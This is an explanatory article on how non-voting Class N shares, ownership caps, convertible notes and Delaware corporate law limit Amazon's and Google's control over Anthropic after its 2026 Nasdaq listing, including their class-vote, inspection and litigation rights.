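# Non-voting shares, ownership caps and absent board seats: the limits on Amazon's and Google's control of Anthropic

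## What Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic and how the terms became known

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon and Google are its largest outside shareholders and together own more than a quarter of its stock, but they cannot vote those shares in director elections and have no seats on the board. Their contracts with Anthropic also cap the percentage of the company each may hold.

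Both investors are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. They rent Anthropic the computing power on which it trains and runs Claude, Amazon with its Trainium chips and Google with its Tensor Processing Units. They also resell Claude to their own cloud customers and develop competing models. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Anthropic's stock market prospectus, which calls the cloud providers “investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors”. Limits on voting restrict Amazon and Google as shareholders but not as suppliers or competitors, and these roles can give them conflicting interests. A shareholder profits when Anthropic keeps its costs down, while a supplier profits when Anthropic buys more chips, and a competitor might prefer that it had fewer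 of them.

### Owning without controlling

A share usually gives its holder an economic stake and a vote. The economic stake is a claim on part of any dividend and of the price if someone buys the company. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. They usually gain control, the power to decide what the company does, by choosing the directors.

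Companies can separate economic rights from votes by creating share classes, which are sets of shares with different rights. Anthropic has done so to an unusual degree. The cover pages of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the classes. Form S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Class A, the stock on sale to the public, carries one vote a share. Class N has the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one, and its holders are mainly strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no economic rights. A body of trustees called the Long-Term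 Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through another class. The reported size of an investor's stake in Anthropic therefore doesn't show how many votes the investor has.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Even an investor with votes could not require the directors to consider only profit.

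Amazon and Google first invested much of their money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares at a price or on terms agreed at the start. If the company's value rises sharply before a note converts, the investor can get shares for far less than their current price. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, whereas the public paid $83 in November 2026. Until a note converts, it does not count toward the holder's percentage of the stock, although the holder already stands to gain from any rise in the share price.

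An investor without votes may still have a board seat or a board observer, who may attend meetings and receive the papers but may not vote. Amazon has neither, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, and court filings from 2025 showed the same for Google. An investor may also have a side letter, a private agreement that gives it rights beyond those attached to its shares, such as a right to certain information. The charter defines the share classes but does not contain side letters, so the words "Class N" are not enough to establish everything that Amazon or Google may ask of Anthropic.

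### Money paid and money promised

Google had bought about 10% of Anthropic by early 2023, in a deal made alongside a large cloud contract. Amazon invested $1.25 billion that September, the first part of a promised $4 billion, and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon ще инвестира още 4 млрд. долара в Anthropic*, a Bulgarian account of a CNBC report. A second $4 billion from Amazon followed in November 2024.

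The 2026 investments were much larger and came with more conditions. In April Amazon invested $5 billion and said it might add $20 billion over time. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had paid at a $380 billion valuation in February and were by then offering to invest at more than $800 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), based on contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus, reported that Google can tie its largest commitment, $30 billion, to revenue targets.

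| Date | Investor | Amount | Instrument | Paid or promised, and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2023 | Google | About $300m, according to press reports | Shares, about 10% of the company | Paid; accompanied a cloud contract |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25bn | Convertible notes | Paid, as the first part of a promised $4bn |
| 2023 | Google | $2bn | Convertible notes | Promised in 2023, since paid |
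| March 2024 | Amazon | $2.75bn | Convertible notes | Paid; completed the first $4bn |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4bn | Convertible notes | Promised in 2024; paid by the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | Google | Over $1bn in January (press reports); $750m due in September (court filings) | Convertible debt for the $750m | Promised for 2025 |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5bn | Infobae lists it with the convertible notes | Paid, at a $350bn valuation |
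| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to $20bn | Financing agreement | Promised, in $5bn tranches that depend on computing-capacity milestones; $5bn apparently paid by October |
| Probably 2026 | Google | $10bn | Infobae lists it with the convertible notes | Paid |
| 2026 | Google | Up to $30bn | Financing agreement | Promised; Google can tie it to revenue targets |
| November 2026 | Google | $10bn | Class N shares at the public offering price | Paid, in a private placement; counts towards Google's earlier promise |

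Press accounts of Amazon's total investment differ. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion, with an option on another $20 billion and a further $15 billion in tranches. Alba and colleagues report about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion to come, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites Amazon's own quarterly report for the same $18 billion. These figures are consistent if Amazon has already paid $5 billion of the $20 billion, which would raise the amount invested from $13 billion to $18 billion and leave $15 billion outstanding. The $20 billion and the $15 billion would then be the same commitment before and after that payment, and adding them would count the same money twice. The best current reading is that Amazon has paid $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more.

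Google's figures are less certain. Infobae dates Google's $10 billion investment to 2024, which is almost certainly wrong, because court filings that surfaced in March 2025 put Google's total investment by then at a little over $3 billion. A 2026 date fits better with reports from that year, including one by the news site Catenaa, of a total commitment of up to $40 billion, made up of $10 billion at once and $30 billion later. The press figures add up to roughly $24 billion paid by the end of November 2026. How much of the commitment remains is unclear. If the November purchase counts toward the $30 billion, $20 billion is left. NDTV Profit, however, describes a $20 billion allowance for new convertible notes, which Google's purchase of shares would reduce by up to $10 billion.

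### The holdings after the stock market listing

In the amendment of 17 November 2026, two days before trading began, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its capital stock after the offering and Google 13.7%. Both stakes consist entirely of Class N shares, which are Anthropic's non-voting stock. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon would hold 33.9% of that class and Google 31.6%, almost two thirds in total.

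Amazon's 14.7% stake, about 1.92 billion shares, understates its interest because Amazon also holds unconverted notes that rise in value with the shares. If it converted all of them, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the company. It stays below that level because it "has elected not to waive" a 12% cap on its ownership. The cap evidently does not count the same thing as the 14.7% figure, which is already above 12%. Google's cap is 14.99%.

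Older figures for Amazon's stake are quite different from the 14.7%, partly because they were calculated differently. In October 2026 Bloomberg calculated a stake of roughly 9%, in a story that also ran as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Bloomberg divided Amazon's holding by the "fully diluted" share count, which includes all the shares that would exist if employees and other holders used their rights to new ones. The 14.7% figure divides by only the shares outstanding, and it also includes notes that Amazon chose to convert at the time of the offering. The two share counts differ enough that, at $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

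Anthropic listed on the planned day. It priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately alongside the offering. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google among the seven buyers but not Amazon. This purchase raised Google's projected stake from about 12.6% to 13.7%, and neither Google nor Amazon sold any stock in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of more than 0.5% agreed not to sell for up to a year.

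The two percentages have changed slightly since 17 November. Anthropic based its projection on an offering of 825 million shares. It then enlarged the sale to 980 million, and the underwriters used their option to buy another 147 million, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*, which cites Anthropic's closing announcement. Anthropic therefore issued 1.127 billion new shares, 302 million more than it had projected. If nothing else changed, Amazon would now hold about 14.4% and Google about 13.4%. At the offering price, Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth about $159 billion.

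### How outsiders learned the terms

Private companies generally do not have to publish their contracts with investors, and for the first years the public knew from press releases how much Amazon and Google had invested but almost nothing about the rights they received. More became known in 2024, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both partnerships to decide whether it could review them as mergers. One test was whether the investor had gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that can make a deal reviewable. To apply that test in the Google case, the CMA had to examine Google's rights over Anthropic. The CMA's published decisions are good evidence of the kinds of rights that existed in 2024 but poor evidence of amounts, because they omit commercially sensitive figures.

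In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over information, so its staff saw terms that no journalist had seen. The report often describes a term without naming the partnership it came from, so it shows what deals between cloud companies and AI developers contain but is weak evidence about Amazon's or Google's deal with Anthropic in particular.

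The first definite ownership percentage came from court filings that the New York Times obtained in March 2025. They showed that Google then owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. The filings did not include comparable details about Amazon.

Before the prospectus, the main source on Amazon's stake was Amazon's own quarterly reports to the SEC, which contain dollar values but no percentage. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) inferred from them that Amazon owned a share in the mid-to-high teens of percent, and reported that Amazon had booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter. In the same reports, Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found $8.0 billion of convertible notes from 2023 to 2025 that were being converted to non-voting preferred stock (preferred stock is paid before ordinary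 shares).

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published less. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' SEC filings and counted eighteen business or investment ties, of which both sides named only four. Amazon's tie was among the four, but Google's two, its equity and its cloud contract, were not. Cape Fear also found that the book values Amazon and Anthropic gave the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Reported gains on such notes depend heavily on each company's own estimate.

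The prospectus is the fullest source, and it became public in stages. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026. Reuters saw a copy in September and reported how much of Anthropic's revenue ran through Amazon and Google, in a story that also appeared as Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The public version followed on 26 October, but the whole table of Anthropic's contractual obligations was empty, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* pointed out. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November.

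The October filing included 33 exhibits, among them an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Large parts of the commercial contracts are redacted. SEC rules let a company withhold details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Rijo reports that the missing details include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, chip prices and several conversion prices. Outsiders can therefore tell that Google may make its funding depend on revenue, but not how close Anthropic is to missing the targets. Rijo's list of the exhibits does not include a side letter with either company. If Amazon or Google has rights of that kind today, they are either in the financing and investors' agreements or in documents that Anthropic did not file.

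## Non-voting shares and the rights they keep under Delaware law

Side letters and financing agreements can give an investor extra rights, but every shareholder also has rights that come with the shares. Those rights depend on Anthropic's charter, the founding document that defines each share class, and on Delaware corporation law, which governs the company. The charter denies Amazon and Google a vote on almost everything. Delaware law gives them a vote on a few changes to the charter and gives all shareholders some rights unrelated to voting.

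### From preferred stock to Class N

Before the listing, Amazon was exchanging its early convertible notes for non-voting preferred stock. When a company is sold or closes down, preferred stockholders usually collect a fixed sum, often what they originally paid, before common stockholders receive anything. If the company does well, they can convert to common stock and share in the gain instead. Venture capital investors normally get votes with their preferred stock, and often a veto over decisions such as issuing new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. Amazon's preferred stock protected its investment but carried no general vote, so it didn't give Amazon a say in how Anthropic spent the money.

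Amazon converted preferred stock and some of its notes into Class N to reach its 14.7% stake at the listing, according to Asianet Newsable, and Infobae reports that Google converted part of its notes too. Class N is common stock, so Amazon gave up its right to be paid a fixed sum before common stockholders. This was a small loss, because that right matters only if the company's value falls so far that common stockholders would get less than the fixed sum, and Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at the offering price.

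A Class N share receives the same dividend as a Class A share. If the board declared 10 cents a share, Amazon would receive about $192 million on its 1.92 billion shares. But the board decides whether to pay a dividend, and Class N holders have no vote in choosing the board.

A public benefit fund will also hold Class N shares, alongside Amazon and Google, so that the fund does not vote, according to a close reading of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to such a fund, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

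### One share through a sale

Suppose Amazon sells one Class N share to an unaffiliated pension fund. While Amazon owns the share, it gives Amazon an economic stake but no vote. When the fund takes ownership, the share becomes Class A under the conversion terms described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the fund gets one vote in elections for the directors whom ordinary stockholders choose. If Amazon instead moved the share to one of its subsidiaries, it would stay in Class N.

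This conversion rule helps Amazon get a full price. Buyers usually pay less for a share without a vote, especially if it has no public market. Because the share changes class on sale, the pension fund gets the same share it could buy on Nasdaq.

The sale also dilutes the votes of the existing Class A holders, who have to share their 49.9% of the total with one more voter. Founder LLC, the founders' company, keeps the same percentage because it owns the single Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* points out that this share has no fixed number of votes. Anthropic recalculates its weight for each vote so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares have *A* votes between them, the Class F share has (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *A*, or about 1.004 × *A*. One more Class A share therefore gives the pension fund one vote and Founder LLC slightly more than one.

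The effect is negligible for a single share but significant for Amazon's whole holding. Anthropic's published totals imply roughly 7.7 billion Class A shares after the enlarged offering. If Amazon sold all of its 1.92 billion Class N shares to outside buyers, there would be about 9.6 billion Class A shares. The buyers would have about a fifth of the Class A votes, or 10% of the general vote, and the earlier Class A holders' share of the general vote would fall from 49.9% to about 40%.

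Amazon could therefore create a large voting shareholder by selling its whole block privately to a buyer it chose, though it would gain no votes itself. If it sold gradually on the stock market, the votes would spread among thousands of buyers. Amazon can do neither for now, because it has agreed not to sell for up to a year after the listing. It is less clear whether a Class N share that Amazon sold to Google would become a voting share. On a simple reading of the rule it would, because the two companies are not affiliates in the ordinary sense of common ownership. But the descriptions of Class N include the word "generally", which leaves room for an exception, and Anthropic's lawyers probably wrote one.

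### The votes that the law preserves

Class N shares have no vote "except where required by law". The most important such requirement is in section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law (*Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*).

A company that wants to change its charter normally needs two approvals. The board first adopts a resolution that recommends the change. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, meaning the voting shares that investors currently own, then have to approve it. Section 242(b)(2) adds a separate vote for a class of stock, even a non-voting one, if the amendment would do any of the following:

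- increase or decrease the number of authorised shares of that class, which is the maximum the company may issue
- increase or decrease the par value of its shares, a nominal amount that rarely matters in practice
- change the powers, preferences or special rights of the class in a way that harms it

If an amendment harms only one series within a class, only that series gets the extra vote. Only the board can propose an amendment, so holders of Class N can only accept or refuse changes.

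A charter can remove the class vote on the number of authorised shares and leave the decision to the company's general voters. Companies with several classes of shares often include such a clause. At Anthropic, it would let Founder LLC, with 50.1% of the general vote, approve an increase in authorised Class N shares even if Amazon and Google objected. The clause is valid only if the company adopted it when it created the class or before it issued any of the shares, or if a majority of the class agreed to it. Published accounts of Anthropic's charter do not show whether it includes this clause.

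Delaware's legislature changed this part of the law shortly before the listing. In a Delaware court case, a stockholder argued that a clause of this kind required a majority of all outstanding voting power. The company relied on an easier rule for listed shares, which requires only more votes for the amendment than against it. Since 1 August 2026, the statute has favoured the company's position. Such a clause now displaces the easier rule only if it says so expressly or requires a larger vote. Anthropic can use the easier rule for Class A, which is listed on Nasdaq, but not for Class N, which is unlisted.

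### Who could block an amendment

Amazon is to hold 33.9% of Class N shares and Google 31.6%, for a combined 65.5%. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* lists their holdings as 1.92 billion and 1.79 billion shares, which implies a total of about 5.66 billion Class N shares.

The law requires approval by a majority of the class's outstanding shares, not just of the votes cast. Amazon and Google could together block an amendment, because the other holders have 34.5% of the class. Neither could block one alone if all the other holders voted for it, because it would pass with 66.1% of the class without Amazon or 68.4% without Google.

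Some shareholders do not vote, and under this test not voting has the same effect as voting against. Amazon could block an amendment if the holders of another 16.1% of the class did not vote or voted against it. Google would need another 18.4%.

Amazon and Google together hold 65.5% of Class N, so they could also approve an amendment over the objections of the other holders, including the public benefit fund if it holds this class. The class vote therefore would not protect those holders from a change that suited both companies but hurt everyone else in the class.

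The percentages depend on conversions and sales. The table compares the projected holdings with what they would be if Amazon converted all its remaining notes into Class N, which its 12% ownership cap currently prevents.

| Holder | Projected shares | Part of Class N | Part if Amazon converted every note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.92bn | 33.9% | About 48% |
| Google | 1.79bn | 31.6% | About 25% |
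| Others | About 1.95bn | 34.5% | About 27% |

With 48% of the class, Amazon could block an amendment if holders of another 2% failed to support it. Amazon's percentage would rise without any purchase if other holders sold their shares, because those shares would leave Class N. If they sold about 1.8 billion shares and Amazon kept all of its own, Amazon would hold half the class and could block an amendment alone.

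The final offering price of $83 lowers Google's projected part of the class by only about 0.2 percentage points. In the projection, Google's $10 billion private purchase would buy 135.1 million shares at about $74 each, but at $83 it would buy about 120 million. The larger public sale does not affect these figures because it consisted of Class A shares.

Anthropic might also be able to avoid the class vote through a merger. It could merge with another company, even an empty subsidiary created for the purpose, and exchange Class N for stock with different terms. Delaware courts have treated mergers and charter amendments as separate legal routes, so a class's right to vote on an amendment does not automatically extend to a merger with the same result. Non-voting stock normally has no vote on the merger itself either. A charter can extend the class vote to mergers, but published accounts of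 Anthropic's charter do not mention such a clause. Without one, holders of Class N would have to rely on the directors' legal duties and, in many mergers, on their right to ask a court to set a fair price for their shares.

### What counts as a class right

Non-voting shareholders' veto covers harmful changes to "powers, preferences, or special rights," a phrase the Delaware Supreme Court read narrowly in January 2024. The case involved two other companies with non-voting stock, the broadcaster Fox and Snapchat's owner, Snap.

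In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters so that stockholders could no longer win damages from officers for breaching the duty of care, which requires officers to inform themselves properly and act with reasonable attention. Fox asked its voting stockholders to approve the change, and Snap got written consent from the holders of a class with ten votes a share. Neither asked its non-voting stockholders, some of whom sued. They argued that stockholders have three basic powers, to vote, to sell and to sue, and that section 242(b)(2) entitled them to a separate vote because the amendments took away part of the power to sue.

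The trial court thought the argument fitted the ordinary meaning of "powers", but ruled against the stockholders because of older cases. The Supreme Court agreed with the result. In *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024), Chief Justice Seitz wrote that the phrase covers the powers, preferences and special rights that the charter gives to a class, including terms that Delaware law adds to every charter by default. The ability to sue officers for careless decisions comes with owning stock in the company, not with owning a particular class, so the non-voting holders had no right to a class vote when they lost it.

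The court relied heavily on a 1942 decision about the W. S. Dickey Clay company. That company had increased the number of shares in a class that ranked ahead of its common stock, and common stockholders would receive no dividends until it had retired those senior shares. Holders of most of the common stock voted against the plan. The 1942 court still denied them a separate veto because their shares kept the same rights, and their position was worse only because more stock now ranked ahead of them. Seitz explains that a class vote requires harm to the "peculiar, or special" quality that distinguishes one class from another.

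Under these decisions, Anthropic's Class N has a veto over a fairly short list of changes. The table shows the likely result for several possible amendments, assuming no contract or charter clause gives the class more protection.

| Amendment | Separate Class N vote? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Class N from becoming Class A on sale | Probably yes | Conversion on sale is a special right of the class |
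| Pay Class N a smaller dividend than Class A | Probably yes | The charter gives the two classes equal economic rights |
| Authorise more Class N shares | Yes, unless the charter removes this vote | The statute lists this change separately |
| Create new stock that ranks ahead of both Class A and Class N | Probably no | Class N keeps its rights, although its position becomes worse |
| Protect officers from damages for carelessness | No | The Fox and Snap ruling covers this case |
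| Remove Anthropic's public benefit purpose | Probably no | The purpose applies to the whole company |

Amazon and Google can therefore defend the value of their shares against unequal treatment and protect their ability to sell. They cannot use the class vote to influence how Anthropic develops AI or whose chips it buys, because those decisions do not change the rights of Class N. Anthropic could probably even create senior stock without their approval, although this could reduce the value of their investment.

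### Inspecting the company's records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder inspect certain company records, even if its shares have no votes. The stockholder must state in writing which records it wants and why, and show that its purpose is proper, meaning related to its interest as a stockholder. Investigating suspected mismanagement or valuing its shares can qualify. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to order the inspection.

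In March 2025 the legislature narrowed the records that stockholders can usually obtain. They are now mostly formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, and recent annual financial statements. Stockholders generally cannot obtain emails or internal technical files. The company may also require stockholders to keep the records they receive confidential.

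For Amazon and Google, the most important part of Section 220 is its purpose requirement. Either could ask for board papers if it had credible grounds to suspect that directors had approved a deal improperly, because the section protects investors against mismanagement. A request for Anthropic's chip plans or model research would be much harder to justify, because a supplier or competitor's obvious use for them would be commercial.

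### Suing over the balancing duty

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have a balancing duty. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected its mission cannot take the directors to court on that ground.

Section 367 also sets a minimum holding for stockholders who sue. In a company without listed shares, they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company has shares listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The minimum depends on shares owned rather than votes, so Class N shares count toward it.

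The listing greatly lowered the threshold for suing. At $83 a share, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $22 billion, a stake very few investors other than Amazon and Google could hold. Now anyone with about 24,100 shares can sue, and smaller holders can combine their shares to reach that number. Amazon and Google can still sue, but most of the advantage their size gave them is gone.

Amazon might sue Anthropic's directors for sacrificing too much profit for safety, or another stockholder might sue them for sacrificing the mission for profit. Either suit would be hard to win, because Delaware law treats directors as having met the balancing duty if they were informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has also warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up business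 opportunities, even if that reduces near-term shareholder value, so a stockholder would find it hard to claim that such a delay was a surprise.

Stockholders may also have a right to sue under the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post from before the listing, quotes Anthropic's statement that groups of stockholders could enforce the agreement if they had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. The statement refers to equity rather than votes, so Amazon and Google might qualify. The post also reports, without verification, an outside adviser's view that the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules.

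### Whether Amazon and Google have waived these rights

An investor can waive some of its legal rights by contract. Delaware courts have been reluctant to let a charter remove stockholders' right to inspect records, but they have accepted in principle that a sophisticated investor can waive such a right in clear terms. Any waiver by Amazon or Google is therefore most likely to be in the investors' rights agreement or the financing agreements.

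Published accounts of those agreements mention no waiver of inspection rights or of the right to sue over the balancing duty. But these accounts focus on money and computing capacity, so a waiver could easily have gone unreported. The statutes establish what Amazon and Google may do by default, but a private promise not to do it would not show in the terms of their Class N shares.

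## Convertible notes and the caps on conversion

Class N rights matter only once Amazon holds shares, and at the end of June 2026 slightly more than half of its interest in Anthropic, by value, was still in loans. According to the investment site INDmoney, Amazon's balance sheet then included $92.5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock and $97.9 billion of its convertible notes. Amazon converted some of those notes into Class N shares when Anthropic listed in November. It kept the rest as notes because a cap limits the percentage of Anthropic it may own.

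### How a loan becomes shares

Suppose Amazon lends Anthropic $1 billion on a note with a conversion price of $2.09, the lower of the two prices that Infobae reports. The note goes through four steps:

1. Amazon pays $1 billion. Anthropic can spend the money at once and owes Amazon $1 billion. Amazon has no shares from this note yet, so its percentage of Anthropic's stock does not change.
2. The conversion price sets the number of shares that Amazon can get. $1 billion divided by $2.09 is about 478 million shares, and this number stays the same however much the share price rises.
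3. An event such as a funding round or a stock market listing allows or requires Amazon to convert.
4. Anthropic cancels the debt and issues 478 million non-voting shares. Amazon pays nothing more.

At $74, the midpoint of the price range at which Anthropic first marketed its shares, those 478 million shares would be worth about $35 billion. The table compares them with the shares from a note converted at the higher price, and with what a buyer in the public offering got for the same money. The last column uses the closing price on 1 December 2026 from Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*.

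| Price paid per share | Shares for $1bn | Value at $74 | Value at $83 | Value at $110.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.09 | 478m | $35.4bn | $39.7bn | $53.0bn |
| $5.05 | 198m | $14.7bn | $16.4bn | $21.9bn |
| $83 (public offering) | 12m | $0.9bn | $1.0bn | $1.3bn |

Amazon made these gains by lending early. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so Amazon could easily have been left with a claim on a failed business.

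The conversion price depends on the year of the investment, but published accounts do not match each payment to a price. Amazon is entitled to 3.48 billion shares in total. If its first $4 billion converted at $2.09 and its second $4 billion at $5.05, it would get about 2.7 billion shares. That would leave 780 million for the roughly $10 billion it invested in 2026, at an average of about $13 each. This price looks too low, because the $350 billion valuation of April 2026 implies about $20 a share. So more than the first $4 billion probably converts at $2.09, perhaps including whatever part of the second $4 billion Amazon paid in 2024.

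Amazon has converted notes at least twice. Around Anthropic's Series G funding round in February 2026, it exchanged some notes for non-voting preferred stock, as Amazon told Fortune. At the listing, it converted more into Class N shares. Protos reports that the prospectus calls the remaining notes "rollover" notes, which suggests that the listing would normally have converted every note and that these carried over because of the cap.

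Amazon's future payments to Anthropic may buy stock directly instead of starting as loans. In Amazon's quarterly report for early 2026, Cape Fear Advisors found the terms of a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon receives convertible notes for each payment until a listing or similar event, and common stock after that. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, which would be in May 2029.

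### What Amazon could claim if it never converted

Until a note converts, Amazon is one of Anthropic's lenders. If Anthropic became insolvent, its lenders would collect what it owed them before any stockholder received anything. Four kinds of terms determine how much a lender can claim and when:

- the maturity date, when the borrower has to repay the loan
- the interest rate, and whether the borrower pays interest in cash or adds it to the debt
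- the events of default, such as a missed payment, that let the lender demand its money early
- the repayment terms, including whether the borrower may repay before maturity

Anthropic describes the notes on page 163 of its prospectus, according to thezvi, but published accounts of the prospectus omit all four of these terms. Readers therefore cannot use those accounts to calculate what Amazon would receive on a note it never converted.

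For now, the right to repayment is worth little compared with the right to shares. On a $1 billion note with a conversion price of $2.09, Amazon would do better with repayment only if the share price fell below $2.09, about 97% below the offering price. Interest makes little difference. Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at a yield of around 8.5%, according to thezvi. At that rate, the note would earn $85 million a year, about the price of one million shares, while it converts into 478 million shares.

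Early repayment would matter much more. If Anthropic could repay a note at face value whenever it liked, it could pay $1 billion to cancel a right to shares worth almost $40 billion. Lenders usually prevent this by requiring their consent to early repayment. Amazon appears to have this protection, since its accounts value its notes at $97.9 billion, which would be hard to justify if Anthropic could cancel them for a few billion.

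The cap could also make the notes' maturity date important. According to NDTV Profit, Amazon held $6.2 billion of notes at the time of the October prospectus. The notes it kept after the listing convert into about 1.56 billion shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the offering price. If the notes matured while the cap still prevented conversion and Anthropic repaid $6.2 billion or less, Amazon would lose almost all of their value. Paying Amazon the value of the shares in cash would take about as much money as Anthropic had in June 2026. Neither outcome seems likely, because the two companies could extend the notes and Amazon could make room under the cap by selling shares.

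### Why Anthropic reported a $72 billion charge

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and a loss before tax of about $80.7 billion. Its operating loss, which counts only revenue and the costs of running the business, was $693 million, Financial Express reports. Most of the difference was a charge of $72.4 billion for changes in the value of financial instruments that Anthropic had sold to investors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, lists these as convertible notes, derivatives and SAFEs. The derivatives are contracts whose value depends mainly on the price of Anthropic's shares. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, gives an investor shares later in return for cash now, but unlike a note it is not a loan.

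Anthropic records its notes at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for them today. When its shares rise in value, a right to buy them at $2.09 becomes more valuable, so the liability Anthropic reports rises too. Suppose the estimated value of a share rises from $20 to $50 in six months. A $1 billion note that converts into 478 million shares would rise from about $9.6 billion to $23.9 billion, leaving aside its smaller value as a loan. Anthropic would report the $14.4 billion increase as a loss for the period, although it would not pay Amazon any cash.

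Anthropic attributes the actual charge to the increase in its valuation from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Its cash balance supports that explanation. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion. If the $72.4 billion had been spending, more than half of the remaining money would have gone. thezvi also reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months.

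The operating loss and the $72.4 billion charge leave about $7.6 billion of the pre-tax loss unexplained. Published accounts do not break this amount down, but some of it probably came from the financing instruments too, for example from issuing notes already worth more than the cash Anthropic received for them.

Anthropic also recorded these charges before 2026. In the first half of 2025 it lost about $12.9 billion before tax, while its operating loss was $2.14 billion. By June 2026, changes in fair value made up $113.2 billion of the $132.9 billion in losses it had accumulated since its founding. The charges continued after June. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a reprint of a Barron's article about the amended filing, puts the non-cash charge for 2026 at $94.3 billion. If that figure covers the same instruments up to the end of September, the third quarter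 added about $22 billion.

OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. Cape Fear cites press reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion in 2025, and attributes the difference to the same kind of revaluation.

If the notes convert, Anthropic will never have to pay the $72.4 billion charge to anyone, so the charge is a poor measure of whether the business makes money. The business had an operating profit of $1.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Legal 500. But other stockholders do bear a cost, because Anthropic gives Amazon shares worth tens of billions of dollars in return for a much smaller sum it received years earlier. This dilutes the other stockholders, meaning that each of their shares represents a smaller part of the company. thezvi advises readers to treat the notes as already converted and to count the shares accordingly.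 An investor who did that and also subtracted the charge from Anthropic's value would count the same cost twice.

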